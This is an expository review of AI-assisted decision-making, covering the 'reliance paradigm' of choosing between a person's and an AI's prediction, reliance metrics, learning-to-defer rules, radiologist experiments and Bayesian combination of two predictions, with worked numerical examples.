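# The reliance paradigm in human-AI decision-making and the case for richer interaction protocols

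## How a person and an AI system reach one decision

In AI-assisted decision-making, a person consults an AI system's output before settling on an answer. A doctor may do this to classify a skin lesion, or a judge to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend before ruling on bail. The person normally stays responsible for the decision. Much of the research treats the outcome as a choice between two finished predictions, the person's and the AI's, and focuses on helping people choose well. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) calls this the reliance paradigm and contrasts it with interactions whose result may differ from both predictions. Researchers disagree about how much limiting the outcome to these two predictions harms decisions, and about whether richer forms of interaction do any better.

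### One scan and two predictions

Suppose a radiologist reads a liver scan and writes down "benign". The screen then shows an AI system's output for the same scan, "malignant". She looks again and enters a final answer.

Ferrario and colleagues define the parts of this scene precisely. A prediction task consists of a set of possible inputs (the scans), a set of possible answers, and a loss function, which is a rule that assigns a penalty to each answer once a biopsy or another check has established the correct one. The simplest loss function gives 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss over many scans is the error rate. The interaction protocol is the rule for who provides what information, in what order, and how the final answer is formed. This answer, which the radiologist and the AI system produce together, is the joint output.

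The joint output equals the radiologist's own prediction if she enters "benign" (self-reliance) and the AI's prediction if she enters "malignant" (AI-reliance). Reliance in the narrow sense covers any arrangement in which the joint output equals one of the two predictions. It excludes someone who moves halfway towards an AI's estimate, although in everyday English that person relies on the AI. A rule that always returns one of the predictions it receives is a selector, and the radiologist acts as one when she picks between the two answers. Deferral is a stricter division of labour, in which a rule assigns each scan either to her or to the AI system and only that party decides it.

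The task and the protocol can vary independently. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in the material. One group worked without AI. The other groups received either a recommendation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, a recommendation with a tool for exploring other interpretations, or evidence without a recommendation. The task content was the same for every group.

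The rapid review of randomized trials in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) screened for studies in which the human has the final say. A person with the final say may still give an answer that neither the person nor the AI system proposed at the start.

The usual hope behind pairing a person with an AI system is complementarity: a joint output more accurate than the person alone and the AI alone. Some authors call it synergy. For a set D of cases with known answers, Ferrario and colleagues define it by the condition

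L(team, D) < min{ L(person, D), L(AI, D) }

where L is the loss over the cases in D. Say the radiologist alone errs on 20 scans out of 100 and the AI system on 15. The pair achieves complementarity if it errs on 14 or fewer. This is the aggregate benchmark, a comparison with whichever single party has the lower average error over all cases. (A harsher case-by-case benchmark takes the better of the two predictions on every single scan, which only someone who already knew the truth could pick.) A selector can meet the aggregate benchmark. If only five of the 100 scans defeat both parties, a radiologist who always picked the right prediction where one existed would err on five.

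People working with an AI often do worse than the AI would alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tabulated earlier studies of AI systems that explain their recommendations. In one study, on spotting deceptive reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with AI assistance, but the AI alone reached 87.0%. A more recent result looks similar. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reached 49.8% accuracy after seeing the AI's answer, while the AI's historical accuracy was about 76%.

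The condition also has limits as a standard of quality. Nobody can check it at the time of the decision, because checking requires the true answers, and two very poor performers meet it if they do slightly better together than alone.

### Eight ways a case can turn out

A study that records the radiologist's first answer has three answers for each scan: her first, the AI's and the final one. Each can be right or wrong, so there are eight possible reliance patterns. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) matches the names that three schools of measurement use for these patterns.

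| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness of reliance | Technology dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | (no name) | detrimental reliance |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | (no name) | beneficial under-reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
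| wrong | right | right | appropriate reliance | correct AI-reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | incorrect AI-reliance | detrimental over-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance |
| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | (no name) | detrimental under-reliance |
| right | right | right | appropriate reliance | (no name) | beneficial reliance |

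The traditional view ignores the first column, so it counts a case as appropriate reliance whenever the final answer is right, even if the AI system merely repeated what the radiologist already thought. Researchers still sort trials by whether the advice was correct. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% of trials with them. Sorting trials this way does not, on its own, show how many of those participants would have been right without any advice.

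Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, objected to this. They care whether people can tell good advice from bad, so they define appropriate reliance as following the AI when it is right and keeping one's own correct answer when it is wrong. In one of their examples, a physician who would have diagnosed cancer unaided receives wrong advice and misses it. This pattern (right, wrong, wrong) differs ethically from that of a physician who would have missed the cancer anyway, but the traditional view counts both as over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues name only the four patterns in which person and AI disagree, and build their measures from them. The technology dominance scheme names all eight because it is meant to capture how the AI's answer influences the final one, for better or worse.

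The word "reliance" describes two of the rows poorly. When both first predictions are wrong and the final answer is right, or both are right and the final answer is wrong, the radiologist has entered an answer that neither the radiologist nor the AI first predicted.

Coding answers as right or wrong also loses information when a task has more than two possible answers. Suppose the correct diagnosis is "abscess", but a radiologist writes "cyst" and the AI outputs "metastasis". Both are wrong, yet they disagree. If the radiologist's final answer is also wrong, it could be her first answer, the AI's answer or a different one. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to keep the answers themselves.

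### From judges and advisors to the reliance paradigm

Before AI advice existed, psychologists used the sequence of first answer, advice and final answer to study how people take advice from other people. They called this setup the judge-advisor system. The advisor gives advice, and the judge receives it and is responsible for the decision. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), a study of self-confidence in AI-assisted decisions, cites a 1995 article on "judge-advisor decision making" from the journal *Organizational Behavior and Human Decision Processes*. According to Schemmer and colleagues, the psychological research dealt mainly with whether judges accept advice.

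The three-step sequence limits the exchange because the advisor gives advice once and never reconsiders it, but the judge can still give any final answer. For example, a judge who first estimated 30 and was then advised 70 can answer 50.

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) restricted the final answer people could give. In the first experiment, 72 crowd workers predicted whether people in a 1994 census dataset earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice trials, each worker completed 40 cases. For each case, the worker made a prediction, saw some information about the AI model's prediction, and then had to choose one of the two predictions as final. Half of the conditions hid the model's prediction, so workers who chose it did so without knowing what it was.

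This design let Zhang and colleagues test whether people follow a model more when it is more likely to be right. When the screen displayed the model's confidence, participants switched to the model's answer more often in cases where that confidence was above 80%, but their final answers did not become significantly more accurate. Participants alone were right in 65% of cases and the model in 75%, and cases that were hard for the model tended to be hard for participants too. Zhang and colleagues suspected that participants had too little knowledge of their own to make up for the model's errors. If so, accuracy was limited more by the answers available than by how participants chose between them.

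Bansal and colleagues set the standard of success as complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone. They argued that a rise in human accuracy proves little if the AI alone would do better still. To leave room for complementary performance, they chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Across 1,626 participants and three tasks, the pairs beat both the person alone and the AI alone in every condition that included AI help. Explanations brought no significant gain over showing the AI's confidence, and they made people more likely to accept its recommendation whether or not it was correct. Designs in which the AI makes a recommendation and the person decides can therefore achieve complementary performance, at least when the two are about equally accurate on their own.

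Schemmer and colleagues then treated the choice between the two predictions as a quantity to measure. Ferrario and colleagues later described this work as one paradigm, citing these three papers as instances, and defined it formally by requiring the joint output to be either the person's prediction or the AI's. The label is retrospective, since the earlier papers were about trust, explanations and team accuracy, and none of them set out to defend a limit on the possible answers.

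### Restricted output and restricted exchange

The formal version has two conditions that are easy to confuse. Restricted output means that the joint output must be one of the two predictions. Restricted exchange means that the parties do not revise their predictions in response to each other before the final choice. A protocol can meet both conditions, either one alone, or neither, and the radiologist example can illustrate all four cases.

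| | The joint output must be one of the two predictions | The joint output may be something else |
|---|---|---|
| **No revision through exchange** | One-round choice. She wrote "cyst", the AI's output is "metastasis", and she submits one of the two. | Averaging. She puts the chance of malignancy at 30%, the AI system at 70%, and the record shows 50%. |
| **Revision through exchange** | A conversation that ends in a choice. She questions the AI system about the edges of the lesion, both adjust their confidence, and she submits "cyst" or "metastasis". | Repeated exchange with a free answer. After several rounds neither first answer looks right, and she submits "abscess". |

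The reliance paradigm is the top left cell. The neighbouring cells are rarer in the literature. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025), a systematic review from Johns Hopkins University, mentions a study that averaged independent solutions from the person and the AI to reach the final verdict. It also describes a bird-identification system in which the user and the AI go back and forth. The system requests and suggests attributes of the bird, and the user decides which ones apply and finally verifies the species that the system proposes.

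A study that compares a one-round choice with a long conversation and a free answer changes both the amount of interaction and the set of possible answers, so any difference in accuracy could come from either. Each can change without the other. Averaging widens the set of possible answers without any conversation, and a conversation might help a radiologist choose better between "cyst" and "metastasis" without adding other possible answers.

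Ferrario and colleagues write that complementarity extends reliance by requiring an active exchange of information. But their formula compares losses and sets no condition on how the joint output is produced, so a one-round choice satisfies it whenever the person chooses well enough. It therefore seems better to treat complementarity as a result that any of the four cells might produce, and to leave open which produces it most often.

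### Interface, answer space and analysis

A given study can restrict the output in three places, and the consequences differ.

The interface is the most visible of these factors. Zhang and colleagues had participants choose between their own prediction and the model's. In the conditions that showed the model's prediction, the software treated any shared answer as final, so participants who had second thoughts after seeing the AI agree could not change their answer. The cases in the two awkward rows of the table above therefore could not occur.

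In some studies, the set of possible answers, rather than a rule, limits the final decision to the person's answer or the AI's when the two disagree. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) kept the judge-advisor sequence for 348 participants who made yes-or-no predictions about income, reoffending and speed dating. In the condition with a single AI advisor, participants made their final prediction freely, but a disagreement with the AI already covered both possible answers, so a rule against a third would have had no effect. When the two agreed, a participant could in principle still switch to the other label. By contrast, one of the tasks of Bansal and colleagues used questions from the American law school admission test with four options each, so a disagreement left two other answers available.

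If answers are given as probabilities, the final answer can differ from both the person's initial answer and the AI's, even on a yes-or-no question, as in the averaging example. Tsuchiya and Baba also asked participants to rate their confidence on a seven-point scale before and after the advice. If the AI disagrees and someone's confidence drops from 6 to 2, they have moved a long way towards the AI's view, but a score based only on labels counts this as self-reliance if they keep the same label.

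Researchers impose that last restriction when they analyze the data. Schemmer and colleagues provide the clearest case, because they leave out all four patterns in which the person's first answer matches the AI's. If the final answer is also the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. If the final answer differs, they doubt that "reliance" is the right word, and they call the move from two wrong answers to a right one "less a matter of reliance than of human-AI collaboration". They accept that such cases matter for complementarity but set them outside their scope. The exclusion is sensible for measuring how well people tell good advice from bad, but a measure of how well the pair performs would be incomplete without the cases in which two wrong answers led to a right one.

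### How common recommend-and-decide designs are

*Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* gives the fullest count of interaction patterns. The reviewers searched five databases for user studies from 2013 to June 2023, screened 3,412 papers and kept 105. Some papers tested several designs, so the review covers 131 interaction sequences. The reviewers sorted these into seven patterns and a category for the rest. A sequence can contain more than one pattern, so the counts overlap.

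| Pattern | What happens | Count |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first assistance | The person sees the case and the AI's answer together, then decides | 67 |
| AI-follow assistance | The person answers, sees the AI's answer, and may revise | 28 |
| Request-driven assistance | The person has to ask for the AI's answer or for supporting information | 25 |
| Secondary assistance | The AI system supplies related information, such as a risk category, but no direct answer | 16 |
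| Delegation | The person or the AI system hands the decision to the other | 9 |
| User-guided adjustment | The person changes the AI's inputs or corrects its output | 9 |
| AI-guided dialogue | The AI system gathers information from the person over several turns, then gives its answer | 6 |

About half of the sequences began by showing the AI's answer, and about a fifth followed the judge-advisor order. Dialogue was rare. In healthcare, the reviewers found 14 instances of AI-first assistance and one of dialogue. Averaging was so unusual that the reviewers put it in the residual category.

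These numbers are stronger evidence that exchange is restricted than that output is. In most of the sequences, the AI system gives its answer once and the person decides, but the review did not count how many interfaces ruled out a third answer. AI-first designs also never record what the person would have said alone, so researchers cannot sort the results into self-reliance and AI-reliance.

The search also ended in June 2023, before much of the work on advice from conversational language models, so its count is out of date. A newer, narrower review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), searched up to December 2025 and found 22 peer-reviewed studies that measure appropriate reliance with objective metrics. Twenty of them had people answer, see the advice and then revise. Four, some of them counted in both groups, showed the advice from the start. The older review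 found the opposite order of popularity. The selection criteria probably explain much of the difference, because several of the qualifying metrics cannot be computed without a first answer. The judge-advisor sequence has become the standard method among researchers who measure appropriate reliance, but the figure of 20 in 22 does not show how often AI systems in general give their advice first.

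## The case for choosing one of the two predictions

A protocol that always returns one of two predictions is simple to build and audit. The software stores the person's answer, the AI's answer and the choice between them, so a reviewer can see which party a wrong diagnosis came from, though not who should be held responsible. Designers do not have to decide how to weigh a doctor's judgement against a probability, or when to end a discussion. A selector can also achieve complementarity if the choices are good.

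In most experiments the person does the choosing. Under deferral, a rule does it.

### Measuring the person's choices

Suppose there are 100 scans, each either benign or malignant. A radiologist working alone labels 75 correctly, and the AI system labels 80 correctly. Their mistakes only partly overlap.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Radiologist's first answer right** | 60 | 15 |
| **Radiologist's first answer wrong** | 20 | 5 |

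With only two labels, she and the AI agree on the 65 scans where both are right or both are wrong. Suppose she leaves those answers alone, so that any change in her score comes from the 35 disagreements. She switches to the AI's answer on 12 of the 20 scans where the AI is right, and she keeps her own answer on 10 of the 15 where it is wrong. That gives her 60 + 12 + 10 = 82 correct answers, two more than the AI and seven more than she got alone.

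The two standard measures of appropriate reliance, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced, are the two rates in that last step. Casolin and colleagues write them as fractions:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to the AI's right answer ÷ all wrong first answers for which the AI was right

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all right first answers for which the AI was wrong

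The radiologist scores 12/20, or 60%, on relative AI reliance and 10/15, or 67%, on relative self-reliance. Researchers need both numbers because someone who followed all the advice would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second. Raees and Papangelis counted ten uses of relative AI reliance and nine of relative self-reliance in the 22 studies they reviewed. The older measure of over-reliance, which ignores the person's first answer, was still more common, with 13 uses.

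Even together, the two rates do not show whether the pair did well, because they do not include the number of cases behind each rate. The radiologist beats the AI because she rejects its advice on 10 scans where it is wrong and only 8 where it is right. If the AI had instead been right in 30 of the 35 disagreements, it would have been right on 90 scans in all. With the same rates of 60% and 67%, she would then have finished with about 81 correct answers, nine fewer than the AI alone.

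### How good the choices have to be

In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) worked out when a person and an AI together beat the AI alone, if the person sees the AI's answer from the start and records no first answer. They call such a pair complementary, though the stricter definition also requires beating the person alone. They consider tasks with two labels and an AI that does better than chance. In each decision, the person adopts a right answer, adopts a wrong one, overrides a right one or overrides a wrong one. With two labels, overriding a wrong answer always produces the right one, so final accuracy is the share of decisions in which the person adopts a right answer plus the share in which they override a wrong one.

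In these terms, the radiologist accepts 72 of the AI's 80 right answers (90%) and 10 of its 20 wrong ones (50%). She overrides the other 10 wrong answers, so her score is again 72 + 10 = 82. A colleague who accepts 80% of both keeps 64 right answers and overrides 4 wrong ones, so he scores 68. The two follow the AI almost equally often, on 82 and 80 scans. His rate equals the AI's accuracy, which is the only rate at which a perfect score is possible, but he finishes 14 points behind her because he accepts fewer of the AI's right answers and more of its wrong ones.

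The general condition takes only a few steps. Let p be the AI's accuracy, a the share of its right answers that the person accepts, and b the share of its wrong answers that the person accepts. Then

final accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − b)

and this exceeds p when

(1 − p)·(1 − b) > p·(1 − a).

The left side is the share of cases in which the person overrides a wrong answer, and the right side is the share in which the person overrides a right one. In a two-label task, then, a pair beats its AI exactly when more than half of the overrides are correct. Rearranging gives a bar for the person's judgement:

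(1 − b) / (1 − a) > p / (1 − p).

For an AI that is right 80% of the time, the right-hand side is 4, so the person has to override wrong answers at more than four times the rate of right ones. The radiologist does so at five times the rate (50% against 10%), while her colleague overrides both at the same rate. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the threshold would be 19. The threshold is higher with more than two labels, because a person who correctly rejects the AI's answer may replace it with another wrong one.

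Schoeffer and colleagues prove two results that follow quickly from this. People who cannot tell right advice from wrong accept both at the same rate, so on average they never do better than the AI. And anyone who follows the AI in less than 2p − 1 of the cases will do worse than the AI, however good their judgement. For the 80% system that threshold is 60%. A person who accepts only 59 of 100 answers overrides 41, and at most 20 of those overrides can be correct, so they get at most 79 cases right.

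Schoeffer and colleagues also applied their method to earlier experiments. In one, on interactive explanations, the AI was right in 67.4% of cases. Participants who saw ordinary static explanations followed it 85.9% of the time and were right in only 61.5% of cases. They correctly overrode it in 4.1% of cases and wrongly in 10.0%, so fewer than a third of their overrides were right. In another experiment, on explanations and fairness, the AI was right only 57.1% of the time. Participants without explanations correctly overrode it in 21.4% of cases and wrongly in 19.0%, which put them 2.4 points above the AI. An AI this weak is easier to beat, because participants only have to override its wrong recommendations at more than p / (1 − p), or about 1.3, times the rate at which they override its right ones.

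Schoeffer and colleagues summarise such results with a score for the quality of reliance. It runs from 0, the worst accuracy possible for someone who follows the AI that often, to 1, the best. The two groups above score 0.29 and 0.53. Part of this gap comes from the AI systems and not from the people, because a participant with no ability to tell good advice from bad would score about 0.33 with the first AI and 0.43 with the second. The score is therefore not quite independent of the AI's accuracy, although Schoeffer and colleagues present it as independent and so suited to comparing studies.

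### Following too often or in the wrong cases

A person can lose accuracy by following the AI at the wrong overall rate or by following it in the wrong cases. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate these two losses. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the final answer is the AI's. They then imagine a rational decision-maker who sees the case and both predictions, knows how likely each prediction is to be right, and picks the better one. This gives four scores, shown here for the radiologist, assuming the scans contain enough information to settle all 35 disagreements.

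| Score | How it arises | Radiologist's example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Always follow the party that is better on average | 80 |
| Benchmark | The rational decision-maker picks freely | 95 |
| Benchmark at the person's own rate | The rational decision-maker must follow the AI exactly as often as the person did | 92 |
| Actual score | What the person achieved | 82 |

The radiologist followed the AI in 17 of the 35 disagreements, 12 times rightly and 5 times wrongly. The third score assumes a rational decision-maker who follows the AI equally often, but only on scans where the AI is right. The radiologist's own answer stands on the other 18 scans and is right on 15 of them, so the total is 60 + 17 + 15 = 92.

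Guo and colleagues call the drop from 95 to 92 reliance loss, which comes from following the AI at the wrong rate, and the drop from 92 to 82 discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. They divide each by the 15 points between the baseline and the benchmark, which gives 20% and 67%. Persuading this radiologist to trust the AI a little more would recover at most three points, while helping her see which of its answers deserve trust could recover ten.

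Guo and colleagues found the same imbalance when they reanalysed the law school questions from the study by Bansal and colleagues. The pairs achieved complementarity but fell well short of the benchmark. People followed the AI more often than the rational decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from poor choices about which questions to follow it on. Guo and colleagues therefore suggest that explanations should help people recognise where the AI tends to fail, not just adjust their general level of trust.

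The benchmark can overstate the losses because its main calculation treats the observed outcomes as if a rational person could have foreseen them. When every case is different, as with written questions, nobody can estimate from the data how often the AI is right on cases exactly like the one at hand. Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious estimate, which groups similar cases, led to the same conclusions. The benchmark also assumes that the rational decision-maker can only pick one of the two predictions, so other forms of collaboration could exceed it. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this problem for numerical estimates.

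### Attempts to improve the choice

Casolin and colleagues tested whether explaining the AI's answer helps people discriminate between right and wrong advice. They randomly assigned 274 participants to receive AI advice alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: the features that contributed most to the prediction, examples of similar cases, or both. None of the explanations improved any form of reliance over advice alone. Those with examples were associated with more reliance on wrong advice, although they seemed to make the predictions easier to interpret. Schemmer and colleagues had earlier found that feature explanations made people better at accepting right advice (relative AI reliance) but did not significantly improve their rejection of wrong advice (relative self-reliance).

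The fairness experiment that Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed supports the same conclusion. Participants' accuracy was 59.5% without explanations, 56.9% with explanations that highlighted task-relevant features, and 58.0% with explanations that highlighted gendered features. The task-relevant explanations led people to follow the AI slightly more often and the gendered ones slightly less often, but neither helped them choose better.

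Other researchers have tried to make people think before they see the advice. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction along with the case, and others had to commit to a prediction first. Committing first brought people closer to the appropriate rate of following the AI, but their discrimination loss was slightly higher. Schoeffer and colleagues found a similar pattern in an image classification experiment with an AI that was right 59.1% of the time. Participants who answered first followed the AI less often, which brought their rate of following closer to 59.1%, but their final answers were less accurate than those of participants who saw the advice immediately.

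The review by Raees and Papangelis is more encouraging about this kind of intervention. They list second opinions and cognitive forcing (designs that push people to engage with a case before accepting advice) among the methods that improved appropriate reliance. Feature explanations, example explanations and displays of the AI's uncertainty were among those with no effect. Overall, they counted seven positive results, five negative and six with no explicit effect.

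These findings may conflict less than they seem to. People who follow the AI less will accept less of its wrong advice, so over-reliance can fall even if they get no better at distinguishing right advice from wrong. Measuring only over-reliance does not show whether they improved. In addition, 20 of the 22 studies used novices, and seven simulated the AI. Casolin and colleagues cite five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced over-reliance when they were easy to understand, and people engaged with them more when a correct answer paid more. Specialists who care about the outcome might therefore choose better than crowd workers do, but the experiments in this review were very unlikely to detect such a difference.

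### Letting a rule choose

Deferral removes the need for the person to judge the AI's advice. Older systems could decline to answer when they were unsure, at a fixed penalty. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), Madras and colleagues introduced the problem of learning to defer in 2018, with a penalty that took the human expert's own decisions into account. A system should not hand over a difficult case if the expert is likely to do even worse on it. In 2020 Mozannar and Sontag published a method for learning the prediction and the deferral rule together. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) describes their method as consistent, meaning roughly that with enough data it leads to the best possible rule. In 2023 Google researchers presented CoDoC, a system for medical images that uses a finished AI model's confidence score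 to learn when to accept the model's reading and when to leave the case to a clinician.

The basic procedure has four steps.

1. Researchers collect cases for which they have the correct answer and the expert's own answer.
2. They train a classifier that predicts the correct answer, or take an existing one.
3. They train a second model, the rejector, to decide from the case which party should handle it.
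4. For each new case the rejector makes its assignment, and only the assigned party decides.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) gives the loss that training tries to minimise. Write x for the case, y for the correct answer, h(x) for the classifier's answer and m for the expert's. The rejector r(x) equals 1 if the case goes to the expert and 0 otherwise. The loss is the average over all cases of

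(1 − r(x))·[h(x) ≠ y] + r(x)·[m ≠ y]

where each square bracket counts 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. One of the two terms always vanishes, so only the mistakes of the party that actually decides count. The best rule defers whenever the expert's chance of being right on such a case is at least as high as the probability of the most likely label. If a scan has a 70% probability of being malignant, the best classifier answers "malignant" and is right 70% of the time on scans like it. If the radiologist is right on 85% of such scans, perhaps because she knows something about the patient that the classifier does not, the scan should go to her.

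To see what such a rule can gain, suppose that half of the 100 scans in the running example are blurred.

| | 50 sharp scans | 50 blurred scans | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Radiologist right** | 37 | 38 | 75 |
| **AI right** | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| **Better party for each kind** | 48 | 38 | 86 |

A rule that sends the blurred scans to the radiologist and leaves the sharp ones to the AI gets 86 right. That is four more than she got by judging the AI's advice herself, and she reads half as many scans. The rule falls short of the 95 that a perfect selector would get because it picks whichever of the two is better on that type of scan, even when the other is right about the particular scan.

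If the success rates are correct, deferring to the party with the higher rate on each kind of case is at least as accurate overall as relying on the better party alone. It is more accurate only if each party has the higher rate on some kinds of case. In practice the rates are estimated, so this guarantee no longer holds. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction* also cites a 2023 proof that finding the best combination of a linear classifier and a linear deferral rule is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known that always finds it.

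Keeping an existing classifier fixed makes the task easier. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) shows that the best rule is then to defer when the classifier's expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than a set threshold. The threshold keeps the expert from receiving too many cases. Training still depends on the expert's past answers, which are expensive to collect. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites recent methods that query only some of the experts on each example or handle missing answers.

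### Assigning cases to radiologists or to the AI

The strongest empirical argument for dividing cases this way comes from an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked them to assess chest X-rays from past patients under four conditions: with the image alone, with the image and the AI's disease probabilities, with the image and the patient's clinical history, or with all three. Every participant worked under all four conditions in random order. In one version of the experiment, they read the same patients' X-rays each time, with breaks of at least two weeks so that they would forget the earlier reading. The researchers compared the assessments with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of these diseases have no definitive test.

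The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the participating radiologists. Seeing them did not improve the radiologists' diagnoses on average, whereas seeing the clinical history did, even though the radiologists' own probability estimates moved towards the AI's predictions. Diagnoses improved when the AI was highly confident and got worse when it was uncertain. Assistance also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed the performance of those who were confident.

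Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own information, which alone would have reduced the benefit of assistance but not eliminated it. They also treated the prediction as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they were looking at. Suppose a shadow on the image justifies four-to-one odds of disease, or 80%. A radiologist who sees the shadow and then learns that the AI also puts the chance at 80% may count the shadow twice and arrive at sixteen to one, or 94%. If the AI's prediction is based only on the same shadow, the right figure is still 80%. This double-counting can make the assisted diagnosis worse than the unassisted one.

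They then used the experimental data to calculate the best way to assign cases. Depending on the AI's prediction, a case could go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with AI assistance, and the calculation included the cost of the radiologist's time. Most cases went to either the AI or a radiologist alone, and few went to an assisted radiologist. This result was calculated from recorded diagnoses, not tested in a hospital. It also assumes that radiologists keep making the same mistakes. If they combined the two sources of information correctly, assistance would be the best choice for many more patients.

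The assisted radiologists could report any probability, instead of having to pick one of two finished answers, and they combined the information poorly. When people do this, a rule that keeps the two predictions separate may work better than a freer protocol. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the paper's authors, has since argued for such a separation with the cardiologist Eric Topol. *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, in the trade publication Radiology Business, reported their proposal that radiologists and AI should divide the work instead of competing for similar tasks.

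Choosing between the AI's prediction and an unassisted human's does not always improve accuracy. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested learned deferral rules on Collab-CXR, a public set of 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read with and without AI assistance. Earlier tests of deferral had mostly simulated the human readings. Average accuracy was 91.9% for radiologists alone, 92.0% for the AI and 92.3% for assisted radiologists. Standard deferral, which chooses between the AI and an unassisted radiologist, reached 92.0%, no better than the AI alone. When the rule could also send a case to an assisted radiologist, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38.2% of cases going to a human reader.

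So assistance, which Agarwal and colleagues found worthwhile for few patients, seems to account for the whole gain here. The two analyses differ in ways that could matter. Sun and colleagues left the cost of radiologists' time out of their accuracy comparison. They also merged the radiologists' readings of each image into one, because no single radiologist had read enough images, and the merged readings may be more consistent than any real radiologist's. Their best rules did not use the X-rays, and one based only on the disease in question did as well as any other, so the gain came from matching diseases to kinds of reader and not from spotting difficult images. Sun and colleagues suspect that standard deferral failed because the dataset was too small for the rule to learn useful patterns. Standard deferral did beat the individual parties on two larger datasets, with 95.0% and 95.3%, and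 the version with assistance reached 98.8% and 96.9%, but they had to simulate the AI's predictions and the assisted readings for those datasets.

### When the AI decides everything

If the AI is more accurate than the person on every kind of case the rule can tell apart, the best deferral rule never defers. In the running example, this would happen if the radiologist got only 30 of the 50 blurred scans right instead of 38. The AI would then decide all 100 cases and get 80 right. The pair would not achieve complementarity, but it would do as well as the AI alone. When people choose for themselves which prediction to use, the pair often does worse than its better member.

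A person who keeps the final say has less to contribute as the AI improves. If the AI is 99% accurate, the person has to override wrong answers at more than 99 times the rate of right ones to improve on it. With an AI that is never wrong, every override is a mistake, and final accuracy equals the share of answers the person accepts. The deceptive-review experiment, in which the AI alone was far more accurate than people alone, was already close to this situation. Guo and colleagues calculated that even a rational decision-maker would have gained only slightly from the human predictions, and they judged the experiment poorly suited to studying complementarity.

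A higher average alone does not justify full automation. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the AI beat most of the radiologists, but the best assignment they found still left some patients to a radiologist alone. Clinical history, which the AI had no access to, improved the radiologists' diagnoses. A hospital that lets the AI read every scan also stops learning how its radiologists would have done, so it needs another way to notice if their performance relative to the AI's changes.

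## The case for combining the two predictions

A selector discards one of the two predictions in every case. If a radiologist and an AI system each put the chance that a lesion is malignant at 70%, a selector returns 70%, as if the second opinion added nothing. The alternative is for each to make a prediction without seeing the other's, and then to combine the two with a formula.

### Two opinions of 70%

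Suppose half of all lesions of this kind are malignant, so the odds are even before anyone looks. The radiologist's 70% corresponds to odds of 7 to 3, and so does the AI's. Suppose also that their evidence is independent. Among malignant lesions, knowing what the radiologist noticed does not help to predict the AI's output, and the same holds among benign ones. Perhaps she went by the patient's history and the AI system had only the image. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, then gives

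combined odds = person's odds × AI's odds ÷ odds before any evidence

which here is 7/3 × 7/3 ÷ 1 = 49/9, or about 5.4 to 1. As a probability this is 49/58, about 84%. Neither party proposed that number, and any average of the two would have stayed at 70%.

Dividing by the starting odds keeps them from counting twice, since both parties already took them into account. If 70% of such lesions were malignant, two reports of 70% would mean that neither party had found anything informative, and the formula would return 70%. If only 10% were malignant, both parties must have found strong evidence to reach 70%, and the combined figure would be 98%.

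When a disease is rare, combining the two predictions can reverse a diagnosis that both parties agree on. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one person in a thousand has the disease, and a doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. After a single flag, the chance of disease is only 6.5%, because there are so many healthy people that false alarms outnumber true ones. After two independent flags, it is 83.1%. A doctor who treats patients only above 50% would not act on either prediction alone, so selecting one of the two would leave a patient with two flags untreated. The standard measures of appropriate reliance leave out this change from two answers of "no disease" to a combined answer of "disease".

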